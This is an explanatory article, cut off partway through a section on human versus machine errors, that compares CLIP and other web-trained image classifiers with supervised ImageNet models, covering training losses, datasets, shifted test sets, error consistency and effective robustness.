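# Whether CLIP and other web-trained vision models fail on different images from supervised ImageNet models

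## The models compared and how differences in error are measured

An image classifier is a program that names the object in a picture, choosing from a list of classes. For roughly a decade from 2012, ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by hand, was the usual dataset for training and testing classifiers. The standard version has 1.28 million training photographs, 1,000 classes and one label per photograph. A classifier's accuracy is the share of separate test photographs for which its top choice matches the label.

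In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI presented CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly without any training on ImageNet's labelled photographs. This matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a widely used supervised network. Each model misclassifies about 24% of the photographs, but these may be much the same photographs or largely different ones. Later experiments have tried to establish how much the errors overlap and what in the training accounts for any difference.

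### How the two kinds of model learn

A supervised ImageNet model has two parts. A network such as ResNet-50 turns the photograph x into a feature vector f(x), a list of about two thousand numbers. A final layer holds one weight vector w for each class and multiplies it with the features to get a score. A function called softmax then turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(class k | x) = exp(wₖ · f(x)) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · f(x))

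If a photograph x has label y, the loss is −log P(class y | x), which is small when the model gives the labelled class a high probability. Training goes through the photographs many times and adjusts all the weights a little at each step to lower the loss. Each class is only a number between 1 and 1,000, and nothing in the procedure separates a polar bear from the snow behind it. If snow helps to tell polar bears from other animals in the training photographs, relying on snow, which researchers call a spurious feature, lowers the loss.

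CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks whose outputs (embeddings) have the same length, so a picture can be compared directly with a sentence. It has no fixed list of classes. To collect image-text pairs for training, Radford and colleagues searched public web sources for images whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. Most of the queries came from Wikipedia, but the list also included every entry of WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and the source of ImageNet's class names. The search terms therefore covered ImageNet's classes, so CLIP's data are somewhat less independent of ImageNet than the phrase "images from the web" suggests.

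Each training step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs (N was 32,768 for CLIP). The image encoder turns the images into embeddings u₁ to u_N, the text encoder turns the captions into embeddings v₁ to v_N, and a scaling step gives every embedding length one. The product uᵢ · vⱼ is then the cosine similarity of image i and caption j. There are N² such products, and only N of them belong to true pairs. The contrastive loss is

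L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ·vᵢ/τ) ) ]

The left-hand logarithm measures how well the model picks out image i's caption from all captions in the batch, and the right-hand one measures how well it picks out the image given the caption. The temperature τ, which the model learns along with its other weights, controls how strongly the highest similarities dominate. Radford and colleagues chose this loss for its efficiency. A language model that predicted captions word by word learned to recognize ImageNet's classes three times more slowly than a baseline that predicted only which words occur, and the contrastive loss was four times more efficient than that baseline.

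Zero-shot classification reuses the matching of images and texts. One writes a sentence for each class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat"), runs the sentences through the text encoder, and assigns the image to the class whose text embedding is closest to the image's embedding. The text embeddings serve as class vectors, like the weight vectors wₖ in a supervised model. The two losses are also similar, because each half of the contrastive loss is a softmax classification loss with 32,768 temporary classes and one example of each. The main difference is that a supervised model stores its class vectors in a table, while CLIP computes them from language.

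Computing them from language introduces a source of error that a supervised model does not have. ImageNet includes both the bird and the construction machine called "crane", and the text encoder cannot tell them apart from the bare word. With the same image encoder, the template "A photo of a {label}." raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over bare class names, and averaging the embeddings of 80 differently worded templates added another 3.5. A linear probe instead keeps the encoder frozen and fits a new final layer on ImageNet's labelled photographs. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) reports that a smaller CLIP model scored 63.3% zero-shot and 75.7% with a linear probe. The testing method alone can therefore change a CLIP model's accuracy by 12 points, so a comparison of errors has to state which method it used. It also has to state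 which CLIP model it tested, because Radford and colleagues trained five ResNets and three vision transformers (networks that process an image as a grid of patches). The 76.2% is for the largest transformer after extra training at a higher resolution.

### Loss, supervision and data

CLIP's training differs from that of a supervised ResNet-50 in nearly every respect. CLIP uses a contrastive loss instead of a classification loss and learns from captions instead of labels. Its dataset is about three hundred times larger, and its captioned web images are a different mix from ImageNet's photographs. If the two models err on different images, we cannot attribute that to any one of these differences from this comparison alone. Other models vary some of these factors and hold others fixed.

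SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, uses a contrastive loss but no text. It makes two altered copies of every image in a batch by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring, and trains the network to pick out, from all the other copies, the one made from the same image. It trains on ImageNet images without their labels. The labels are used only afterwards, to train a linear classifier on the learned features, which reached 76.5% accuracy, level with a supervised ResNet-50. Comparing SimCLR with a supervised ImageNet network keeps the photographs the same and changes the loss and the supervision. The distortions also differ, because SimCLR needs stronger colour distortion than is useful in supervised training.

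In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) pretrained the same architecture with class labels on three datasets: ImageNet's 1.28 million images, a larger ImageNet collection of 14.2 million images and about 21,000 classes, and JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million images. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the three versions scored 81.3%, 85.4% and 87.5%. JFT-300M was labelled automatically and about 20% of its labels are noisy, so the JFT-300M version differs from the other two in label quality as well as in the size and content of its data.

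Hashtags are cheaper than manual labels but have drawbacks, which *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) explains. Some, like #cat, describe what is in the picture, but others, like #repost, do not. People also leave out most of what a picture shows, and a few hashtags account for a large part of all use. In *Billion-scale semi-supervised learning for image classification* (2019), Yalniz, Jégou and colleagues addressed these problems with a method that later comparisons list as SWSL (for "semi-weakly supervised learning"). They pretrained a large "teacher" network on a billion social-media images with hashtags that correspond to ImageNet classes, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. They used the teacher to rank the billion images for each class, trained a smaller "student" network on the top-ranked ones with an ordinary softmax loss, and fine-tuned the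 student on ImageNet too. A ResNet-50 student reached 81.2% accuracy, against 76.4% for the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone. The images came from the web, but ImageNet's list of classes influenced their selection twice, first through the hashtags and then through the teacher's rankings.

The DINO models train on web images without captions or labels. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a student network to reproduce a teacher network's output for a different crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The student also has to predict the teacher's output for image patches that only the teacher sees. Most of the 142 million training images are the closest visual matches, from a pool of 1.2 billion web images, to pictures in curated datasets that include ImageNet. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled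 the approach up to 1,689 million images selected from public Instagram posts, plus others retrieved for their similarity to existing datasets. Batches containing only ImageNet photographs make up 10% of the training. Neither model therefore shows the effect of training on web images alone.

| Model | Loss in pretraining | Supervision in pretraining | Pretraining images | Where ImageNet's labels enter |
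|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | classification | human labels | ImageNet, 1.28 million | throughout |
| SimCLR | contrastive, image with image | none | ImageNet, 1.28 million | final linear layer |
| CLIP | contrastive, image with text | captions | web, 400 million | nowhere, if zero-shot |
| BiT (largest) | classification | automatic labels | JFT-300M, 300 million | fine-tuning |
| SWSL | classification | hashtags, then a teacher's labels | social media, pool of 1 billion | teacher and fine-tuning |
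| DINOv2 | student-teacher | none | mostly web, 142 million | final linear layer |
| DINOv3 | student-teacher | none | Instagram, 1,689 million, plus other datasets | final linear layer |

BiT and SWSL are pretrained on web-scale data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels, which makes them supervised ImageNet models too. If their errors resemble CLIP's, the web images are a likely cause. If their errors resemble those of a plain ResNet-50, the difference between CLIP and ResNet-50 may instead come from the captions, the contrastive loss or the fine-tuning.

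The content of a training set can matter separately from its size and supervision. In a small test, Siméoni and colleagues trained the same self-supervised model on a raw pool of images, on a selection balanced across visual concepts, and on a selection retrieved for its similarity to existing datasets. Compared with the raw pool, retrieval raised accuracy by 1.9 points on ImageNet but only 0.4 on ObjectNet, which tests objects in unusual positions. Balancing raised it by 0.6 and 2.0 points, respectively. Loss and supervision were identical in all the runs, so the results suggest that the choice of images affected which test benefited more. The evidence is weak, however, because the differences are small and the table gives no error bars.

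### The test sets

ImageNet's own test photographs come from the same collection effort as its training photographs. Five other test sets keep ImageNet's class names, or some of them, and change the pictures:

- ImageNet-V2 holds new photographs that its makers gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could.
- ImageNet-R holds renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, cartoons, toys and embroidery.
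- ImageNet-Sketch holds black-and-white drawings, about 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.
- ObjectNet shows everyday objects in unusual settings, rotations and viewpoints; 113 of its 313 classes overlap with ImageNet's.
- ImageNet-A holds unaltered photographs of 200 classes, which its makers kept because a ResNet-50 got them wrong.

ImageNet-A consists of images chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. A ResNet-50 therefore scores close to zero on it, and another model's lead over ResNet-50 there is partly a result of how the images were chosen.

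### What it means to fail differently

The claim that two models fail differently can refer to whole test sets, kinds of image within a test, or individual images. Across test sets, one model may keep its accuracy on sketches while the other loses half of it. Researchers often express this contrast as effective robustness, which is accuracy on the shifted test beyond what accuracy on the ordinary test predicts. Within a test, one model may do badly when something covers part of the object, and the other when the object is small. For individual images, researchers compare the two models' answers photograph by photograph.

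Two models can have the same accuracy on every test set and in every category and still misclassify different photographs. A gap in overall accuracy, however, always means that one model is right and the other wrong on some images. The largest BiT model has an accuracy of 87.5% on ImageNet and a ResNet-50 has 76%, so they must differ in correctness on at least 11.5% of the test photographs.

The simplest way to compare two models' errors on individual images is error inconsistency (d), which Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues define as the share of test images that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly. Because d depends on accuracy, they mostly compared models with ImageNet accuracy between 74% and 78%.

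Error consistency corrects for accuracy explicitly. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed it in *Beyond accuracy*, borrowing a statistic, Cohen's kappa, that social scientists use to compare two people who rate the same items. The observed agreement is the share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong, which is 1 − d. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would show by chance:

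expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the models are right and wrong on exactly the same images, 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less than that. When both accuracies equal p, the term 1 − expected agreement becomes 2p(1 − p), and the formula reduces to

kappa = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p))

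If two models were each 76% accurate and their errors were independent, exactly one of them would be right on 2 × 0.76 × 0.24 = 36.5% of images. The table compares that case with two cases with less disagreement, using counts out of 1,000 images.

| Case | Both right | Both wrong | Exactly one right | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors, d = 36.5% | 578 | 58 | 365 | 0 |
| d = 25% | 635 | 115 | 250 | 0.31 |
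| d = 15% | 685 | 165 | 150 | 0.59 |

*(Counts are rounded.)*

Each model makes 240 errors on the 1,000 photographs and shares 165 of them with the other, so exactly one model is wrong on 150 photographs. The kappa of 0.59 means that their errors are strongly correlated. The same pair of models can therefore be described as having correlated errors and as differing on many images. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa for models of equal accuracy as the share of responses that one model would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed agreement. They also caution that kappa is hard to interpret when accuracies differ widely and noisy when there are few images.

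Both measures record only whether an answer is right. If one model labels a heron as a flamingo and the other labels it as an umbrella, both measures count this as agreement, although most people would say the models had failed differently.

The other limit is that the formula for agreement expected by chance treats every image as equally hard, which they are not. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, found that every model in their study classified 46.0% of ImageNet's validation images correctly and that every model failed on 11.5%. Suppose two models with 76% accuracy share those easy and impossible images, and their errors on the remaining 42.5% are independent. One model would then be right and the other wrong on about 17.6% of all images, and their kappa would be about 0.52. This calculation is only an illustration, since the two percentages depend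 on which models Meding and colleagues included, and a CLIP model might well solve some of the images that were impossible for theirs. Still, a kappa of around 0.5 between two ImageNet classifiers is weak evidence that they work in similar ways, because shared difficulty could produce most of it.

The same arithmetic shows how much a rule like ImageNet-A's can distort a comparison. In the pair of models at 76% with d = 25%, model A gets 240 photographs wrong, and model B gets 125 of those right. On a test made up of only those 240 photographs, model A would score zero and model B would score 52%, although the two are equally accurate overall. Filtering by model B's errors instead would reverse the scores.

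## Accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet

The best zero-shot CLIP model of 2021 and a supervised ResNet-101 are equally accurate on ImageNet's ordinary test photographs. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP was more accurate, by 6 to 74 percentage points, on each of five test sets that keep ImageNet's class names but use different pictures.

### The 2021 comparison

| Test set | Supervised ResNet-101 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | Difference (points) |
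|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

CLIP's lead over ResNet-101 on ImageNet-R means that exactly one of the two models is right on at least 51.2% of the images. CLIP gets only 11.1% of the images wrong, so ResNet-101 can be right where CLIP is wrong on at most 11.1%. The models' errors on these renditions therefore differ a great deal, mostly because CLIP gets many images right that ResNet-101 gets wrong.

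The larger leads are too large to be explained by chance in which images were sampled. According to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), ImageNet-A has 7,500 images, ImageNet-R has 30,000, and ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet have about 50,000 each. Even with 7,500 images, the sampling error in measured accuracy is about one percentage point either way.

A more serious problem is that ImageNet-A's images were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them. ResNet-101 is a deeper version of that network, so its 2.7% accuracy largely results from this selection. CLIP's average lead is 41.2 points across all five shifted sets and still 32.9 points without ImageNet-A.

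CLIP leads on shifted images even when the architectures match, although architecture could account for another part of the best CLIP model's lead over ResNet-101, because that CLIP model is a vision transformer. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) tested supervised and CLIP versions of the same networks in *Interpreting CLIP*. A supervised ViT-B/16, a mid-sized transformer, scored 80% on ImageNet and averaged 41% on the five shifted sets, while OpenAI's CLIP version scored 68% and 60%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 70% and 30% with supervised training, and 60% and 44% for CLIP.

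The zero-shot procedure might also favour CLIP. Each of its class vectors is an average over many sentence templates, and such templates can describe more than photographs. The list in *Perception Encoder* (2025), which presents a later CLIP-type model, includes "the embroidered {c}", "the toy {c}" and "a sketch of a {c}", where {c} stands for the class name. ImageNet-R contains embroidery and toys. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* uses a separate template for some of the tests, such as "This is a sketch of a [CLS]" for ImageNet-Sketch. A supervised ImageNet model is given no comparable information about the type of image. The comparison with ResNet-101 does not separate the effect of the templates from that of the image encoder, so some of CLIP's lead may come from the templates.

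Class names matter less, at least on the tests in the table. Radford and colleagues measured their effect by giving CLIP each test's own class names instead of ImageNet's. This raised CLIP's accuracy most on YouTube-BB, a set of video frames, where it added 26.9 points. YouTube-BB has a class "person", which ImageNet lacks, so researchers score an ImageNet model by counting the answers "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as "person". Using the test's own names added 2.3 points on ObjectNet and changed nothing on the other four shifted sets in the table.

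CLIP may also have seen some of the test images during training. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for near-copies of the images in 35 test datasets. They found a median overlap of 2.2% and estimated that the copies raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points. ObjectNet cannot have any overlap, because its photographs are newer than CLIP's training data, and CLIP's lead there is 39.7 points. Nobody could check how many copies the detector missed among 400 million images. The search also covered only near-copies, and a model can learn what drawings of bananas look like from web images that include none of the test drawings.

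Radford and colleagues reported that CLIP reduced the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. This was the largest reduction among their CLIP models, with the gap averaged over seven tests, the five in the table and two sets of video frames. On ImageNet-V2 alone, the gap is 11.9 points for ResNet-101 and 6.1 for CLIP, a reduction of 49%. On ImageNet-Sketch, it is 51.0 and 16.0 points, a reduction of 69%. Subtracting the table's figures does not give a valid gap for the other three sets, because they cover only some of ImageNet's classes. A model choosing among 200 classes has fewer ways to be wrong than one choosing among 1,000, which helps explain how CLIP can score higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues therefore calculated ordinary accuracy on the matching subset of classes.

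In *CLIP*, the web page that introduced the model, OpenAI conjectured that supervised models "cheat" on benchmarks, like a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past questions. On this view, an ImageNet model learns patterns that hold only in ImageNet's photographs, and zero-shot CLIP does better elsewhere because it never trained on those photographs. Consistent with this, fitting a classifier to ImageNet's labels raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but not its average accuracy on the shifted tests. But Radford and colleagues were more cautious in their paper, noting that CLIP can still rely on spurious features that its web images share with a test, and that its larger and more varied data, or its captions, might explain its advantage on the shifted tests.

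### Effective robustness

Models that are more accurate on ImageNet are usually more accurate on shifted tests too, so a model's high score on sketches may be what its ImageNet accuracy would predict. ResNet-101 and the best CLIP model are easy to compare because they are equally accurate on ImageNet. Most pairs of models differ in ImageNet accuracy, so comparing them requires knowing what shifted accuracy to expect from a model with a given ImageNet accuracy.

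Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed a way of estimating this in 2020. They tested many ImageNet models on the seven natural shifts that Radford and colleagues later used (as opposed to synthetic distortions, such as added noise). Shifted accuracy rose with ImageNet accuracy in a regular way, and the points lay close to a straight line once both accuracies were on the logit scale. For an accuracy x, written as a fraction,

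logit(x) = ln( x / (1 − x) )

An accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has a logit of 2.2 and 99% has a logit of 4.6. The scale stretches the two ends, where a gain of one point is harder to achieve, and it keeps the fitted line from predicting accuracies below 0% or above 100%. The function expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a logit back into an accuracy. The expected shifted accuracy of a model with ImageNet accuracy x is then

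β(x) = expit( w · logit(x) + b )

A linear regression on a set of baseline models, usually supervised ImageNet models, supplies the slope w and the intercept b. The effective robustness ρ of a model f is what remains after subtracting the prediction from its actual shifted accuracy:

ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β( ImageNet accuracy of f )

In an invented example with only two baseline models, model A scores 60% on ImageNet and 40% on a set of sketches, and model B scores 80% and 60%. On the logit scale, A's scores are 0.41 and −0.41, and B's are 1.39 and 0.41. The line through these points has a slope of about 0.83 and an intercept of about −0.74. A new model C scores 70% on ImageNet, which is a logit of 0.85. The line predicts a sketch logit of 0.83 × 0.85 − 0.74 = −0.03, or about 49%. If C scores 65% on the sketches, its effective robustness is 16 points.

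Model D scores 90% on ImageNet and 72% on the sketches. It is the most accurate of the four on sketches, but the line predicts about 75% for a model with its ImageNet accuracy, so its effective robustness is −3 points. Taori and colleagues called any gain in accuracy on shifted data "relative robustness". By that standard, D still improves on A and B.

Crabbé and colleagues fitted such a line to the accuracies that Taori and colleagues had collected, using the average over the five shifted sets in the table above. The slope was 0.76 and the intercept −1.49, with a correlation of 0.99. The next table applies this line to some of the models they tested. YFCC-15M, LAION-2B and DataComp are collections of web images with text that other researchers have used to train CLIP models.

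| Model | ImageNet (%) | Shifted average (%) | Line's prediction (%) | Effective robustness (points) | Share of accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 70 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 43 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 80 | 41 | 39 | +2 | 51 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP on YFCC-15M | 32 | 18 | 11 | +7 | 56 |
| ResNet-50, OpenAI's CLIP | 60 | 44 | 23 | +21 | 73 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI's CLIP | 68 | 60 | 29 | +31 | 88 |
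| ViT-L/14, OpenAI's CLIP | 75 | 72 | 34 | +38 | 96 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP on LAION-2B | 74 | 66 | 33 | +33 | 89 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP on DataComp | 79 | 76 | 38 | +38 | 96 |

*(The last three columns are calculations from rounded accuracies and may be off by a point. All CLIP models are zero-shot.)*

Both supervised models lie almost exactly on the line, and every CLIP model in the table lies above it, by amounts ranging from 7 points for a ResNet-50 trained on YFCC-15M to 38 points for the best large transformers. Training a CLIP model on web images therefore does not guarantee a large gain. The YFCC-15M model is also less accurate on the shifted sets than the supervised ResNet-50, at 18% against 30%. Its effective robustness is positive because it does better than expected of an ImageNet model with 32% accuracy, but an ImageNet model that weak is of little practical interest.

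### A different reference test

The baseline models in this calculation were trained on ImageNet. ImageNet is also the reference test used to set the expected accuracy of every model, including those that never trained on it. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of reference test can determine which kind of model looks more robust.

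One study compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. It used two reference tests: ImageNet and a held-out part of YFCC-15M, whose images were labelled automatically by matching their captions with ImageNet's class names. On a plot of ImageNet-V2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the line for the YFCC models lay above the line for the ImageNet models except at very low accuracies, so the YFCC models seemed more robust. When the same ImageNet-V2 accuracies were plotted against accuracy on the YFCC test, the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher.

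The reversal happens because a model does best on images like those it trained on. A YFCC model lacks the advantage that an ImageNet model has on ImageNet's test photographs, so its accuracy on them is low compared with its accuracy on other images. The line therefore predicts low accuracy on the other images, and the model exceeds that prediction. Anything that lowers accuracy on the reference test without changing accuracy on the sketches will look like a gain in robustness. On the invented line above, a model with 60% on the sketches has no effective robustness if its reference accuracy is 80%, but 11 points if its reference accuracy is 70%.

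Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary supervised classifiers, which are trained without captions. Some were trained on ImageNet and others on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten classes. On CIFAR-10.2, a shifted version of CIFAR-10, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points when CIFAR-10 was the only reference, but 0.6 points when the calculation also included ImageNet accuracy. With ImageNet as the only reference, the ImageNet models looked less robust than the CIFAR-10 models.

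Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both reference tests at once. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on the web test, the expected shifted accuracy is

β(x, y) = expit( wₓ · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b )

On the logit scale, this is a plane instead of a line. Effective robustness is again the actual shifted accuracy minus the prediction. To fit the plane, Shi and colleagues trained ResNets on ImageNet, on web data, on mixtures of the two in different proportions, and on subsets of different sizes. The mixtures matter because they produce models with many combinations of the two reference accuracies. The comparison with YFCC involved 103 models, and a second, with 15 million image-text pairs from LAION, involved 107. Shi and colleagues left out ImageNet-A because of how its makers selected the images.

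| Web training data | Shifted test | Effective robustness, ImageNet as reference (points) | Effective robustness, both references (points) | R² of the line | R² of the plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | ImageNet-V2 | +1.7 | −0.2 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| YFCC | ImageNet-R | +3.4 | +1.1 | 0.879 | 0.965 |
| YFCC | ImageNet-Sketch | +1.9 | +0.9 | 0.928 | 0.945 |
| YFCC | ObjectNet | +3.3 | +1.3 | 0.903 | 0.936 |
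| LAION | ImageNet-V2 | +1.4 | 0.0 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| LAION | ImageNet-R | +9.5 | −0.7 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| LAION | ImageNet-Sketch | +8.7 | −1.1 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| LAION | ObjectNet | +4.2 | +1.8 | 0.849 | 0.906 |

*(Effective robustness is the mean for models trained only on the web data named. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the fit accounts for, across all models in the comparison.)*

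With the plane, the average gain of the YFCC models falls from 2.6 points to 0.8, and that of the LAION models from 6.0 to zero. The starting figures are smaller than those calculated from Crabbé and colleagues' line partly because Shi and colleagues fitted their line to all the models together, so the web-trained models pull it upwards. The ImageNet models therefore fall below it, by 5.1 points on average in the LAION comparison. This gap of about 11 points between the two groups disappears with the plane.

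The change in R² is most striking for LAION on renditions and sketches. ImageNet accuracy alone poorly predicts how well these models classify drawings, but adding the LAION test makes the prediction accurate. On ImageNet-R, it reduces the average prediction error from 9.2 points to 1.3.

Some of this improvement comes from the method itself. A regression with two predictors fits at least as well as a regression with one, and the fitted plane passes through the middle of all the models, including the web-trained ones. Models left out of the fitting are a better check. Shi and colleagues downloaded transformer-based CLIP models from OpenCLIP, a public collection. For those trained on LAION, average effective robustness was 22.6 points with ImageNet as the only reference and 1.3 with both. It fell from 38.9 points to −1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch and from 39.8 to 7.5 on ImageNet-R, where a noticeable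 gain remained. SLIP models, which add SimCLR's image-to-image loss to CLIP's, also retained some gain, with their average falling from 10.6 points to 3.2. Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from SLIP, because SimCLR's altered copies may change the training distribution.

The plane cannot be applied to OpenAI's CLIP models because it requires a test set drawn from the training data, and OpenAI has not released its 400 million images. Given the OpenCLIP result, the same explanation likely accounts for most of the gain in the 2021 table, but this is an extrapolation from models trained on other data.

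Shi and colleagues assume that ImageNet and the web tests are close to each other compared with the shifted tests. This is doubtful if a web collection contains many drawings, paintings and toys, because a test sampled from it would then partly measure accuracy on those kinds of images. That would explain why the LAION test predicts accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R so well. The plane would then trace the CLIP models' advantage on drawings to a broader training distribution, rather than show that the advantage is unreal. Shi and colleagues themselves say that the shifted tests may be less of a shift for models trained on large web collections.

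### The share of accuracy a model keeps

Crabbé and colleagues acknowledged the result with two reference tests but kept ImageNet as their only reference because they were asking a different question, how accuracy changes from ImageNet's photographs to the shifted sets. By that standard, they considered zero-shot CLIP more robust "without doubt". Besides effective robustness, they reported shifted accuracy divided by ImageNet accuracy, a simpler measure that needs no fitted line.

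OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 keeps 96% of its ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets, while the supervised ResNet-50 keeps 43%. The supervised ViT-B/16 keeps 51%, although it is the most accurate model on ImageNet in the table of Crabbé and colleagues' results above. CLIP's training procedure does not produce this robustness by itself, because CLIP models trained on ImageNet photographs with their original web text kept only about a third of their accuracy.

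One fault of the quotient is that it tends to rise with ImageNet accuracy, even for ordinary supervised models. On the line that Crabbé and colleagues fitted, a supervised model with 60% on ImageNet keeps 39% of its accuracy, and one with 90% keeps 61%. This trend cannot explain CLIP's advantage in the comparison of the two ResNet-50s, because the CLIP model keeps more despite being less accurate on ImageNet. A bigger problem is that the quotient divides an average that includes two 200-class tests by accuracy on all 1,000 classes, so the 96% does not mean that CLIP loses only 4% of its accuracy to the shift. The average also includes ImageNet-A, on which a ResNet has little chance of doing well. In Radford and colleagues' table, leaving out ImageNet-A raises the share that ResNet-101 keeps from 43% to 52%, while CLIP's stays at about 96%.

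The raw accuracies on the shifted sets partly answer whether the two kinds of model fail on different images. They show that a supervised ImageNet model gets many drawings and unusual photographs wrong that a CLIP model gets right. This holds whichever reference test is used, because that choice doesn't affect the accuracies on the shifted sets. Someone who needs a classifier for drawings would have good reason to prefer the CLIP model.

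Effective robustness with ImageNet as the reference shows that the pattern is not a side effect of higher accuracy in general. A CLIP model and a supervised model can make equally many errors on ordinary photographs but very different numbers of errors on drawings. This measure cannot establish that CLIP has learned to deal better with unfamiliar images, since drawings may not be unfamiliar to it. The plane with two references addresses this by predicting accuracy on the shifted sets from accuracy on both ImageNet and the CLIP models' own kind of data. For YFCC and LAION, CLIP models do about as well as predicted. This makes the content of the training data the most plausible source of the difference, but does not prove it, because the web-trained models also differ from the supervised ones in their loss and their supervision.

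All of these measures work with averages over whole test sets, so they leave open which photographs each model gets wrong on ordinary ImageNet.

### Later zero-shot models

Zero-shot scores have risen since 2021. Among the models that Crabbé and colleagues tested, the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp did best, with 79% on ImageNet and an average of 76% on the five shifted sets. OpenAI's version of the same network scored 75% and 72%. The DataComp model is four points better on both, so its effective robustness is unchanged at about 38 points. The version trained on LAION-2B has nearly the same ImageNet accuracy as OpenAI's, 74%, but averages only 66% on the shifted sets. ImageNet accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to shifted accuracy, even among CLIP models with the same image encoder architecture. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are best read as a lower bound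 on what zero-shot models can reach in 2026.

*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026) evaluated 60 small CLIP models, trained on 3 million or 12 million captioned images, on 40 datasets that included ImageNet and its five shifted versions. For most image encoders, zero-shot performance fell once the text encoder grew beyond a certain size, but the accuracy of linear probes on the same image encoders did not fall. A CLIP model's zero-shot accuracy on a shifted test can therefore be lower because of its text encoder, without its image features being any worse for classification.

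## Whether models and people err on the same images

Much of the evidence on which images models get wrong comes from vision scientists at the University of Tübingen, who wanted to know whether networks recognize objects the way people do. They showed the same pictures to networks and volunteers and calculated kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when errors are identical. Their data include kappas between pairs of networks. CLIP and supervised ImageNet models can also each be compared with people, and may differ from them in separate ways.

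### Networks trained with and without labels

*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared 24 supervised ImageNet models with eight networks trained with a contrastive loss on images alone, including three versions of SimCLR. These eight used ImageNet's labels only for the final linear classifier.

The test images were edge drawings, black silhouettes and cue-conflict images. A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and the shape is the correct answer. On all three sets, kappa between a supervised and a contrastive network was as high as kappa between two networks of the same kind. Kappa between two people averaged 0.32, and kappa between a network and a person was far lower than between two networks. In *Beyond accuracy*,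 Geirhos and colleagues had measured a kappa of 0.07 between a supervised ResNet-50 and people on cue-conflict images, compared with 0.33 between people.

Replacing the classification loss with a contrastive one, while keeping the photographs the same, thus changed the pattern of errors very little. This makes it less likely that CLIP's errors differ only because its loss is contrastive. The evidence is not conclusive, because none of the eight networks learned from text, and all of them ended in a classifier fitted to the same labels as the supervised networks.

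Kappa doesn't measure which wrong answer a network gives, so it didn't show one difference. As the researchers added more noise to the pictures, ResNet-50 began to label almost all of them "knife", while SimCLR and two other contrastive networks began to label them "clock". People spread their wrong answers roughly evenly over the categories.

### Fifty-two models and ninety people

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 sets of altered images, with 85,120 responses from 90 people. In a darkened room, each volunteer saw an image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, then clicked on one of 16 everyday categories such as chair, dog or airplane. The short exposure makes people more comparable to networks that process an image in a single pass, though people might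 have done better with more time.

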